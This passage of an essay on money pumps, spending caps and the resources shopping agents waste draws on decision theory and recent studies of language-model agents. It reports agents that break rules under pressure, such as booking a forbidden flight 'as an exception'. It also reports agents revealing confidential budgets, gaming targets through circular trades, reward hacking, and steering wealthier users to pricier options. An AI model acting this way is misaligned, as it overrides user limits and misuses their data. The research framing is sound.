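Gustafsson has a version for this case. Suppose the agent knows it will have exactly three opportunities to swap, and that a hotel it declines will still be available at the next opportunity. At the last opportunity it will swap whatever it holds, because its rule always favors the next hotel in the cycle. Reasoning backward from there, it works out that if it declines the first swap, it will make the other two and end up with the Cedar. If it accepts the first swap, it will make all three and end up back at the Alder,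 six minutes later. It prefers the Alder to the Cedar even after losing six minutes, so its foresight leads it to swap all three times.

Gustafsson doesn't rely on this version, because it assumes the agent would keep trusting its own judgment even after making an irrational choice. He prefers the version in which an agent pays at the start to keep what it has. Others have built different pumps for agents with foresight. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) uses a persistent exploiter, and Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* modifies the offers so that the agent takes the loss by following its own dominance reasoning.

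Gustafsson also extends his version so that the agent pays more than $1 million in its first trade for something it could have kept for free. A $200 cap would block that payment, but it would not apply if the agent gave up a month of the user's evenings instead.

Foresight also uses computing power. Yudkowsky notes that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation in complicated problems, so a sensible agent will tolerate some waste. An agent that used 200,000 tokens to plan how to avoid the hotel cycle would have done better to repeat the cycle ten times.

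Another way out is resolute choice, making a plan and keeping to it even when a later choice looks tempting. The agent could decide at the start to book one hotel and stop. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but argues that rationality doesn't require anyone to be resolute. Gustafsson goes further and rejects six accounts of how resolute choice might work. He argues that an agent acts irrationally if it keeps to the plan while preferring to abandon it. If it instead changes its preferences to match the plan, it escapes the pump by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to discredit.

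He also rejects the idea that making a plan could leave an agent unable to deviate from it. People who make plans can still break them, he says, and an agent that could remove its later options would face a different decision problem. Both objections seem right about people but largely irrelevant to software. A developer can write ordinary code that blocks a second reservation, so that the language model can't make one. This changes the decision problem, but the user has no reason to mind.

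But a plan protects only the resources it covers. The plan "Never pay to go back to a hotel you have left" would stop the ten-cent version of the pump at the third swap, but it would not stop the free version. A plan can also be too strict. An agent that always stopped at its first booking would miss a much better hotel that became available five minutes later.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a more flexible policy, under which an agent never chooses an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. He designed it for agents with incomplete preferences, which may neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as exactly equal. Suppose an agent has no preference between the Alder and the Birch, and saving or losing a few minutes wouldn't give it one. It might switch from the Alder to the Birch, then back again. It would end up with the same hotel after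 using four minutes and 8,000 tokens, although neither switch went against its preferences.

Nothing forces this agent to make the second swap. That is a drawback for an exploiter, because the agent might stop halfway, but the user loses the four minutes whether or not the agent was forced to waste them. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes unexploitable agents, whose preferences can't force them into a sure loss, from what it calls opportunistic agents, which never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Users need their agents to meet the second standard, which is stronger.

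Thornley's policy prevents the waste. The agent already turned down the Alder with no time lost, and the Alder with four minutes lost is strictly worse than that, so the agent stays at the Birch. He shows that an agent following the policy never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C) and that it knows which trades are coming and can reason backward from them.

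The three-hotel agent fails the first condition. It starts with the Alder, moves to the Birch and then sees the Cedar. The policy now rules out both of its choices. It can't take the Cedar, because it has already turned down the Alder, which it prefers to the Cedar. It can't stay at the Birch either, because it would be turning down the Cedar, which it prefers to the Birch. A simpler rule that restricts only new swaps, and always lets the agent keep what it has, would stop the cycle after one swap. But the agent would then be ignoring its preference for the Cedar, and its preferences would still be inconsistent.

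Gustafsson would object that the options an agent turned down earlier are a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what it does now. For most of his argument, he assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* takes this to mean that the agents have no memory, and calls the assumption very restrictive. *a confusion about preference orderings* similarly says that a money pump works only if past trades don't affect what the agent wants now. The assumption is debatable as an account of rationality, but it may describe some software quite well. An agent that loses its record of earlier swaps when a session ends will treat the Alder as a new hotel.

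Whether Thornley's policy works therefore depends on what the agent records. Suppose the agent without a preference between the Alder and the Birch records only the hotel and the money spent. Its entry when it left the Alder was "Alder, $0", and its entry if it went back would be the same. The two are equal, so the policy allows this swap and the next hundred. If the record includes time and tokens, the comparison is between "Alder, $0, 0 minutes, 0 tokens" and "Alder, $0, 4 minutes, 8,000 tokens". If the agent counts the minutes and tokens used as losses, the second is worse and the policy blocks the swap.

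The policy is less useful for the phone number. When the agent sells the number to the first shop for $2, it may not know that a second shop will charge $10 to leave it out. With a record of the first sale, the agent could see at the second shop that paying $10 is inconsistent with its earlier choice. It could then save the $10 by disclosing the number there too, but both shops would have it. The agent can no longer withhold the number from the first shop and disclose it only to the second, which would have left the user $8 better off than selling it to the first and paying the second, with one disclosure either way.

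Nobody else in the transaction can easily keep this record for the agent. Each hotel has records of only its own bookings and cancellations, and a payment verifier has records of only the mandates that reach it. The agent can count its tokens and read a clock, but it can't tell whether its user spent those four minutes waiting by the phone or making dinner.

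## How a money cap shifts costs onto resources without a limit

In the hotel example, a lower cap could only have reduced the waste. But when an order costs slightly more than the cap, the cap can lead an agent to bring the price down by giving away something other than money that it would otherwise have kept.

Suppose a desk chair is worth $300 to a user. It costs $210, the agent's spending cap is $200, and the shop takes $15 off for a phone number that the user would pay $25 to keep private. The agent gives the shop the number and pays $195. Including the $25 loss of privacy, the chair has cost the user $220. Without the cap, the agent could have paid $210 and kept the number private, so the user is $10 worse off.

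Given the cap, the agent chose well. Its only alternative was not to buy the chair, and the user still gains $80 from the order. Even an agent that knew exactly how much the user valued keeping the number private would have placed the order. Without the cap, that agent should disclose the number only if the user values its privacy at less than the $15 discount. With the cap, the threshold for the same discount is seven times as high, at $105, which is what remains of the chair's $300 value after the payment.

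Economists call the value of one more unit of a limited resource its shadow price. In this example, raising the cap by $10 would be worth $10 to the user, but raising it by $5 would be worth nothing, because the agent still couldn't pay $210.

Suppose the agent's objective is to get the chair for as little money as possible, and that personal data appears neither in the objective nor in any limit. The user wants to maximize *V* − *m* − *vd*, where *V* is what the chair is worth, *m* is the payment, *v* is the value of keeping the number private, and *d* is 1 if the agent discloses it and 0 if not. The agent maximizes *V* − *m*, subject to the cap on *m*. Since *d* doesn't appear in its objective, it would disclose the number to save one cent. If the user valued the number's privacy at $200, this agent would leave the user $95 worse off than if it had bought nothing.

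But this agent would also have taken the discount without a cap, so the cap didn't cause its mistake. The cap does change the behavior of an agent that weighs data as the user does, and of one that tries only to complete the purchase within its limit and uses a discount only when it needs one.

For those agents, the cap matters only in a narrow range of prices, which with a $15 discount runs from just over $200 to $215. A $150 chair needs no discount, and a $230 chair is too expensive even with one. Few orders would fall in the range by chance, but a shop that knew the cap could list the chair at $214 and offer $15 off for a phone number. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) tests whether agents keep such a limit secret. In the experiment, a buyer's agent shops for headphones with a $200 budget that it must keep strictly confidential, and talks to a seller's agent for up to four turns.

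### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about objectives that include only some of what a person values. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that includes some of the attributes, and the machine pursues it as far as it can.

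Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could still trade some of an unmentioned attribute for more of a mentioned one, so it wouldn't have settled. In the chair example, the mentioned attribute is the money left over, and the unmentioned one is the facts that shops don't yet know. An agent that has pushed the price as low as it can has given shops every fact they would lower the price for.

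This isn't always bad, because the savings might be worth more than the facts. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the person's well-being eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the objective mentions. One condition is that the set of possible states above any given level of well-being is compact. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The other condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough to reduce well-being that far.

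Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its objective includes only two of these. Whichever two they choose, the combined value of all four rises at first and then falls below where it started.

Some of these conditions fit a shopping agent well. Users generally prefer more money, more free time and more privacy. An agent can't save more than $210 on a $210 chair, so a large enough loss of privacy would outweigh any saving.

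The exchange condition, that giving up a little of any attribute always makes room for a little more of another, holds only partly here. A phone number can't be given up a little at a time, and many shops offer nothing for it. The lowest possible level also differs between resources. Giving one shop a phone number usually does limited harm, whereas a long contract or a stolen identity could do far more harm than any discount would offset. The theorem therefore poorly predicts the loss from a single order when it says the loss is unlimited.

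The machine in the model also never stops looking for improvements, and the theorems depend on this. An agent told to find the cheapest chair has that kind of objective, but an agent told to buy a chair for under $200 can stop at the first one that qualifies. A spending mandate sets a limit and doesn't by itself give the agent such an objective, which would have to come from the user's instructions or the agent's training.

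Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two solutions. In the first, the machine leaves unchanged every attribute that its objective doesn't mention, so any gain in the objective is a real gain. For the chair, this would mean never disclosing the number. Combined with the $200 cap, that rule would prevent the purchase, and the user would miss out on the $80 gain. In the second, the person keeps updating the objective to include whatever matters most at the time. This would take the user's attention, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof assumes that the machine gives up unmentioned attributes only in exchange for a gain in its objective. The hotel agent wouldn't meet that assumption, because it used up an hour and gained nothing.

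### Rewarding the part that is easy to measure

Economists studied a similar problem in human jobs decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would put more effort into teaching the skills on the test and less into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

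One of their models concerns a contractor remodeling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor can divide attention in any way between speed and these unmeasured qualities, and the job is worthless if the unmeasured qualities get none. A bonus for speed would draw all the contractor's attention to speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus. This result depends on contractors being willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the homeowner asks.

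Rewarding the measured task does less harm, and may even help, when work on one task also advances the other. An agent that compares more shops to save money might also find one that asks for less personal data.

Unlike a bonus, a cap doesn't reward the agent for staying further below it. But developers could create a similar incentive by training agents to save money or ranking them by how much they save. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea to AI. In their model, a number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far an agent follows its evaluation instead of the user's real goals. The agent gives anything the evaluation misses only 1 − λ times the weight the user does. They prove that such an agent never puts more effort into the unmeasured qualities than the user would want, and usually puts in less.

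This distortion may be too small to matter, even though they call it inevitable. Suppose the evaluation counts each dollar saved at its true value and ignores privacy. The agent then values the $25 phone number at (1 − λ) × $25. Without a cap, it would accept the $15 discount only if λ were above 0.4. If λ were 0.1, it would value the number at $22.50 and refuse the discount.

### What a cap prevents

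A cap also blocks some purchases, so the user doesn't share the data those purchases would have required at checkout. *LLM eBay* (2026) simulated a market for specialized language models and found that limiting buyers' budgets reduced the share who took part, but didn't change the quality of matches for those who did. The budget test covered only participation and matching, so it doesn't rule out other losses.

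A cap can protect users from an agent that misuses what it knows about them. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models information about fictional users and asked for recommendations from fixed lists of flights, health insurance plans and PhD programs. Eight systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users than to poorer users who made the same request. Asking for the cheapest flight didn't always prevent this. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. A numerical price cap nearly eliminated the gap in most of the capable models, but not in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

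Agents don't always give up personal data to save money. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, asked six models to choose between two retailers selling the same batteries. One charged $15.00 and didn't sell customer data, and the other charged $12.50 and did. Each model answered 100 times and always chose the more private retailer, compared with 70% of people.

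This evidence is weaker than it looks because the prompt plainly described each retailer's data practices, which a real checkout page rarely does. The prompt also listed the private retailer first, and reordering the options in the researchers' multiple-choice tasks substantially changed the models' answers. The models also had no spending limit. With a $14 cap, an agent could have bought the batteries only from the retailer that sells data.

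*PrivacySkills* (2026) tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on tasks they could complete by using public information, opening confidential sources or asking the user. Without any privacy guidance, the models opened confidential sources in 30% of runs, even though they had enough alternatives. General privacy instructions had little effect, and labels showing how intrusive each source was reduced the figure to 24%, but using both roughly halved it. An agent that knows its user's wishes can do better, but it may still not follow them.

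### Experiments with tight budgets

No published experiment appears to have varied an agent's spending limit and measured how much personal data it gave away. A direct test would have agents shop for the same chair under caps of $200 and $215 and count how often they entered a phone number.

The closest evidence concerns computing power. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models haggled with one another over 50 products. The buyers' budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's wholesale cost. Lower budgets led to bigger discounts, with a gap of nearly 9% between the highest and lowest average price reductions. But weaker models with low budgets were also more likely to haggle until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had named a final price. A buyer whose budget is below the seller's cost should leave, yet some agents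 kept using computing power on a deal that couldn't happen.

But with generous budgets, buyers tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell within the budget. Some paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller their budget, which they had been instructed not to reveal unless necessary. The DeepSeek models and the newer GPT models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3) did not overpay in this way. Raising the cap to $250 to protect the phone number might lead a weaker agent to pay more than $210 for the chair, which could easily wipe out the $10 benefit.

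Agents may also respond too little to their budgets for a cap to change much. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave models an allowance for research tools and included some questions that needed an expensive search. Answering one of these cost about 322 units in total. GPT-5.4 used the expensive search in 0% of runs with an allowance of 202 units, 0.9% with 370 units and only 2.6% with 644 units. An agent this insensitive to its budget might not trade data to stay within it. A payment cap would be harder to overlook, though, because a verifier would reject an order that exceeded it.

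Limiting one kind of loss doesn't necessarily increase another. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested a code guard that checked an agent's binding steps. The guard prevented nearly all unauthorized agreements and neither reduced nor increased disclosure. The test didn't vary the budget, so it is only indirect evidence about money caps.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) examines a harder situation, in which an agent can't reach its goal without breaking a rule. In one case, the agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without flying, and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The agent booked a flight "as an exception". Across the paper's tests, high pressure reduced GPT-4o's rule-following score from 0.711 to 0.545 and raised its success rate from 0.609 to 0.690. Asking the model to check its own plan for violations didn't prevent the decline.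 Gemini 2.5 Pro also broke more rules under pressure, but its success rate fell.

Jiang and Tang list a shortage of money as one source of pressure but don't test it separately. The chair purchase would create a similar conflict if the user had also asked the agent not to share the phone number, because the agent couldn't buy the chair without breaking either that request or the cap. A verifier would enforce only the cap, so an agent that put the purchase first would share the number.

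## How inconsistency is measured when a resource has no price

An agent that gives a shop its user's phone number to save one cent may be inconsistent, or it may place no value on phone numbers. To find out which, a researcher has to test whether the agent's choices are consistent with one another. Any test for waste also requires some prior idea of which resources the agent can waste.

If the agent moves its reservation from the Alder to the Birch, then to the Cedar and back, without using any time, tokens or money, its behavior could be described as a preference cycle. It could also be described as getting exactly what it wants, because it likes switching hotels. Both descriptions fit, since a goal that refers to the agent's whole history of swaps can explain any behavior. The cycling is a flaw only if it uses up something worth keeping.

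Measuring inconsistency requires a measuring stick, which is a quantity for counting the agent's losses. The difficulty of finding one is the measuring stick problem. Money makes a good stick because it adds up across decisions and because more of it is better if nothing else changes. If the agent pays $1 for each of the three swaps, it has wasted $3 regardless of its hotel preferences. Minutes and tokens nearly have both properties, so the hotel agent's losses were easy to count.

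The harm from disclosing personal data doesn't rise steadily with the number of disclosures. If the first shop to get a phone number sells it to a data broker, giving it to nine more shops may do little further harm. Two facts can also be harmless separately but harmful together, as when a birth date and a postal code identify someone. Keeping more facts private isn't always better either, since users want a courier to have their number and a restaurant to know about their allergy. Reputation doesn't even have a natural unit. A canceled booking may not affect a user's reputation with a hotel chain but may hurt it with a guesthouse owner who remembers names.

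Some tests work without a complete scale for measuring the resource. In general, though, the less information a test requires about a resource, the less it shows about how much of that resource the user has lost.

### Counting cycles

The simplest test needs no prices or units. A researcher offers the agent every pair of options on a list, records its choices and counts the sets of three that form a cycle. A list of ten hotels has 45 pairs and 120 sets of three.

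A count of cycles means little without knowing how many would occur by chance. The three pairwise choices among three options can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so an agent that flipped a coin for each choice would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Some tests score a set of choices only if the first two form a chain, such as the Birch over the Alder and the Cedar over the Birch, because otherwise the third choice can't complete a cycle. On those tests, the same agent would produce a cycle half the time.

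*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, includes measurements of how often language models acting as judges made choices that formed cycles. This happened in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

A researcher can count cycles among contracts or reputations as easily as among hotels. But a cycle that wastes six minutes counts the same as one that leaves the user with three phone contracts. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* describes an alternative from 1985, which finds the largest set of choices consistent with a single ranking. For the three hotels, that means discarding one choice out of three, which doesn't measure the lost time either.

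Counting also misses conflicting exchange rates. The agent that sold a phone number for $2 and then paid $10 to withhold it elsewhere made only two choices, which didn't form a cycle.

### Contradictory choices under a budget

Choices under a budget reveal more, because they show what else the buyer could have had for the money. Suppose coffee costs $1 and tea costs $2, and someone buys one coffee and two teas for $5 when two coffees and one tea would have cost $4. The next day coffee costs $2 and tea costs $1, and they buy two coffees and one tea for $5 when the first day's order would have cost $4. They chose each order on a day when the other was cheaper, so no fixed taste in drinks explains both choices, assuming the buyer would always rather have more. The numbers come from *Revealed preference with optimal transport*.

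The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to longer chains. One order is revealed preferred to another if the buyer chose it when the other cost no more. If *p*ₖ are the prices and *x*ₖ the quantities in purchase *k*, then *x*ₖ is revealed preferred to *x*ₗ when *p*ₖ·*x*ₖ ≥ *p*ₖ·*x*ₗ. The buyer violates GARP if a chain of these preferences leads from order X to order Y, and the buyer also chose Y when X was strictly cheaper.

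Economists care about GARP because of a theorem by Sydney Afriat. As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) sets out, a buyer's choices satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function would make each choice the best the buyer could afford.

GARP is hard to satisfy over many choices. *GARP-EFM* (2026) applies the test to an experiment in which 154 people each chose under 50 budgets, and only 20 passed. A softer measure, Afriat's efficiency index, shrinks every budget by the same percentage until the contradictions disappear. The coffee drinker's index is 0.8 because, with less than 80% of the $5, they could not have afforded either order on the day they rejected it.

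GARP doesn't require prices to be in money. Suppose a researcher gives an agent five points to spend for its user in each of two rounds. In the first round, saving the user an hour costs one point and keeping a fact private costs two. The agent saves one hour and keeps two facts private. In the second round the prices are reversed, and the agent saves two hours and keeps one fact private. As in the coffee and tea example, the agent has violated GARP.

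In this example, the loss can be measured in the resources themselves. Over the two rounds, the agent saved three hours and kept three facts private. With the same points, it could have saved three hours and kept one fact private in the first round, then saved one hour and kept three facts private in the second, for a total of four hours and four facts. As long as the facts are equally sensitive, we can tell that this is better for the user without deciding what an hour or a fact is worth.

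### Turning contradictions into money

The money pump index measures the same kind of contradiction in dollars. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, imagine a trader who knows what a shopper will buy. The trader buys each order on the day it is cheap and sells it to the shopper on the day they want it. The trader makes $1 a day from the coffee drinker. The index divides the total profit by what the shopper spent, which gives $2 out of $10, or 20%.

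For a longer chain of purchases, the profit is the sum of *p*ₖ·(*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₊₁), where the first purchase counts as the one after the last. Every term contains a price, so the profit can't be calculated if the user's phone number has no price at a shop.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of supermarket purchases by 494 American households. Of these, 396 violated GARP, but the typical violation was worth about 6% of the food budget, or $12.80 in an average month. Under a pass/fail test, four-fifths of the households would have been classed as irrational, although a perfectly informed trader could have taken little from them.

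The money pump index and Afriat's index can disagree sharply. In a version of one of the paper's examples, a shopper makes three purchases for a total of $1.20, and the trader can extract 99 cents. The money pump index is 82.5%, but Afriat's index is 1, the score for fully consistent choices. In two of the purchases, the rejected order cost exactly as much as the chosen one, so shrinking the budgets by any amount removes the inconsistency. Afriat's index reflects only the smallest price difference between chosen and rejected orders, while the money pump index adds up the differences across all three purchases. The money pump index is therefore better for a user who wants to know what an agent could lose.

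The formula that put the phone-number agent's loss at $8 adds up everything a trader could extract from the whole record, whereas Echenique and colleagues average over separate violations. It also gives a loss for some choices that GARP allows. If the user had $100 to spend at the first shop and $90 at the second, the two choices would satisfy GARP, since someone might care more about privacy when they have less money, but the formula would still give a loss of $8.

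The stricter standard seems right for money, because $8 saved at one shop can be spent at the next. It suits time less well, because ten minutes saved on a quiet Monday can't be carried over to Tuesday.

### Finding a price for something nobody sells

A researcher can supply the missing prices by setting the trade-offs, as in the example with hours and facts. *Revealed Rationality* proposes doing this with language models. A model would receive a role and a budget, then divide the budget among groceries, retirement investments or, in one version, time for different tasks.

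Another way is to infer a shadow price from what the agent already does. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) did this with hotel rooms in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* They combined a few features, such as the view, the floor and free cancellation, with nightly prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 to make 480 possible rooms, then paired these at random into 240 choices. A model then chose for a user who, according to the prompt, relied on it for every decision.

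The next step is to fit a statistical model in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a room's score, and the room with the higher score is more likely to be chosen. Dividing a feature's effect on the score by the effect of a dollar gives the feature's shadow price. If free cancellation added 0.6 to the score and every extra HK$100 subtracted 0.2, the agent would be choosing as if free cancellation were worth HK$300.

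The method gave meaningful values for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though they were generally higher than those in a study of human hotel guests. The values rose when the prompt described the user as a business traveler and fell when it described the user as a student, as they should for a sensible assistant. Smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave unusable results. They kept choosing the first room whatever it offered, and some of the fitted values implied a preference for higher prices.

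A shadow price fitted to many choices is an average, so it can hide the inconsistency a researcher is looking for. An agent that pays HK$100 for free cancellation on one website and HK$500 on another might appear to value it at HK$300. The researcher has to estimate the price separately in each setting and compare the estimates.

To test how consistently an agent values a phone number, one shop could raise a discount until the agent discloses the number, and another could raise a fee for withholding it until the agent stops paying. If the agent discloses the number for a $3 discount but pays up to $12 to withhold it, two shops that found both limits could cost the user the $9 difference.

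The opposite pattern also loses money. An agent might demand $12 to disclose the number but pay at most $3 to withhold it. It would then refuse an $11 discount for the number at one shop, but give the number to another shop to avoid a $4 fee. If it had taken the discount and paid the fee, the user would have been $7 better off, and the agent would still have disclosed the number only once.

People tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) reports the reverse in language models that reason before answering. If the reversal extends to personal data, which the paper didn't test, an agent built on such a model would accept less in exchange for its user's privacy than it would give up to regain it.

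Some agents may have no single limit to find. For example, they might accept $5, refuse $7 and accept $9. Tak and colleagues check for this with gambles. They raise the chance of winning from 0% to 100% in steps of five points and lower the model's score if it switches its choice more than once.

Even if an agent's shadow price is single and stable, it may differ from the user's. An agent that always discloses the number for $3 will pass all of these consistency tests, even if its user values privacy at far more than $3.

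### Apparent contradictions

Two conflicting choices may only be noise. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), language models decide which teammates to join. Each team's value is based on its members' skills, minus a penalty for coordinating them. GPT-4's choices became nearly random when two teams differed by less than about 0.15 in value per member. For Llama-3, the threshold was about 0.22. In one of the paper's examples, a pair is worth 0.10 to each member and a group of three is worth 0.02 to each, a gap too small for either model to judge reliably.

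Repeating each question many times shows whether an agent's inconsistency is noise or a cycle. A noisy agent changes its answer to the same question, while a cyclic agent answers each question the same way every time but gives answers to three questions that don't fit together. Taking the majority of five answers to each question would steady the noisy agent but would only make the cyclic agent repeat its cycle more reliably.

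Noise in an agent's choices still wastes the user's time. If the hotel agent flipped a coin at each of 30 opportunities to swap, a counterparty would find it harder to steer, but it would still move the reservation about 15 times and use half an hour.

Errors in the data can also create contradictions. Supermarket records contain shelf prices, which may differ from what shoppers paid after discounts. Echenique and colleagues couldn't rule out that the households were rational and that such errors caused all the violations they found. Their test is deliberately conservative and misses some real inconsistency, so this result doesn't show that the households were rational.

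Circumstances can also change between choices. Suppose the first shop's marketing department calls the user six times in a week, and the agent then pays $10 to keep the number from the second shop. Calling its choices inconsistent would penalize the agent for learning from the calls. Echenique and colleagues checked one version of this problem by comparing purchases in and out of peak season, and found no sign that seasonal tastes caused the violations.

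The hardest problem is that the record omits relevant facts about the shops, such as whether the second one sells its customer lists. An agent that pays more to withhold a number from a riskier shop is not being inconsistent. To rule out differences in risk as the explanation, a researcher could describe the two shops in identical words, swap their names at random and vary only the price.

This allowance can go too far. If an analyst may add recipients, risks and moods after seeing the choices, no agent will look inconsistent, just as a taste for switching hotels could explain any number of swaps. The user therefore has to list what matters before the analyst sees the choices.

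### What tests of language models find

Tak and colleagues tested several families of models on four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, with questions about money and morals. One question asked whether $100 today is better than $105 tomorrow, and they then repeated it with the options swapped. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering, whatever their family or size. Without reasoning, many models failed basic requirements.

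But cycles can be rare even without reasoning when the options are simple. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* had 12 models choose between investments described only by expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning. When a model chose A over B and B over C, it also chose A over C between 85.7% of the time, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and 100% of the time, for four models including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Random choices would do so 50% of the time.

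The same models did much worse when offered a third investment that was worse than both of the others, though this should have made no difference. On a scale where 1 means that the odds of choosing one original investment over the other stay the same, scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, whose odds changed roughly fifteenfold. Such a shift rarely reverses a clear preference but can decide a close one. A hotel might therefore be able to steer an undecided agent by listing an unattractive extra room.

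Those transitivity scores also come from averaging each pair of options over both orders to cancel the models' bias toward a position on the list. A shopping agent usually sees a page in only one order, and that order can strongly affect what it chooses.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how inconsistent models are in trade-offs that have no market price. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini and Grok, read pairs of short scenes in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and chose the worse violation. The scenes covered seven kinds of violation. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

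In 36 of the 60 sets, a model's leanings fitted a single ranking, far more often than chance would predict, since coin flips over 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking about once in 416 tries. But when Wasson and colleagues required the model to follow its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the scenes changed the results in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, a violation moved in Grok's ranking from the worst of the seven to the second least bad.

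Averaging hid nearly all of this inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues combined the 12 sets for each model, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, but for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok that ranking matched none of the 12 sets. Users don't see this average because they get one answer at a time.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models every pair from lists of 50 items, repeating each question with different wordings and in both orders. The models judged which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Even when the wording and order were fixed, their choices broke a consistency rule more often than any single noisy ranking could explain.

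This rule is stricter than a ban on cycles. If a model chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, it must also choose A over C at least 90% of the time. Choosing A over C only 60% of the time would break the rule without creating a cycle. Some choices did form cycles. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

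Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings, each consistent, and that its answers mix them. Similarly, three voters who each have a consistent ranking can produce a cycle by majority vote, and so can the hotel agent's three criteria. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, but in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained only one ranking. Inconsistent answers also don't always reflect preferences. Cities have a correct order by population, so a model that contradicts itself about their size is making factual mistakes.

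If the explanation is right, an agent could prioritize savings in one purchase and privacy in the next, which would produce conflicting rates like the phone-number agent's.

Exchange rates between goods without prices have had less attention. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated how much weight models give to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment, first using 15 standard questionnaires and tasks, then using three games in which these aims conflicted. The method also estimates how often a model plans only one step ahead, repeats its last move or chooses at random, to separate such errors from preferences.

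The weights from the questionnaires didn't consistently predict what the models did in the games, but weights from one game helped predict behavior in the others. This suggests that watching a shopping agent fill in forms is a better way to measure how much it values its user's privacy than asking it.

The closest thing to a GARP test on personal data is *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024). Thirty-nine models rated five moral statements on a scale, including one that using personal data without consent is acceptable if society benefits greatly. In each of 161 rounds, a model had to pick from 100 combinations of ratings, and an artificial price determined how far it could raise one rating without changing another. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers. About two would do so by chance, so some of the consistency is real, but the other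 32 models were hard to distinguish from random choosers. The seven models all date from 2024, and giving an opinion about data use is very different from disclosing personal data such as a phone number.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that language models look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others. It also found no GARP tests of models trained with newer methods that don't assume a single consistent ranking.

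### An experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have run a pump on an agent and measured the loss in time, data or another unpriced resource. In most of the tests described here, the agent answers separate questions. In a pump, it would hold a reservation and receive a series of offers to swap it, with its earlier swaps still in view, so it might notice that it was back at the Alder.

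The nearest case is *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated economy in which language models run competing firms. Under pressure to meet performance targets, some of them arranged circular trades, as people do in some accounting frauds. In a record of who traded what with whom, this would look like a money pump, but the agents did it on purpose because each sale counted toward a target. Someone who looked only at the goods traded, and not at the targets, would have wrongly concluded that the agents had cyclic preferences.

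## Personal data

Economists have paid people for their personal data and found that they often put conflicting prices on the same data. Computer scientists have counted the facts that agents reveal while they shop, browse and negotiate, and found that agents mostly give personal data away for nothing.

### Why data is hard to trade

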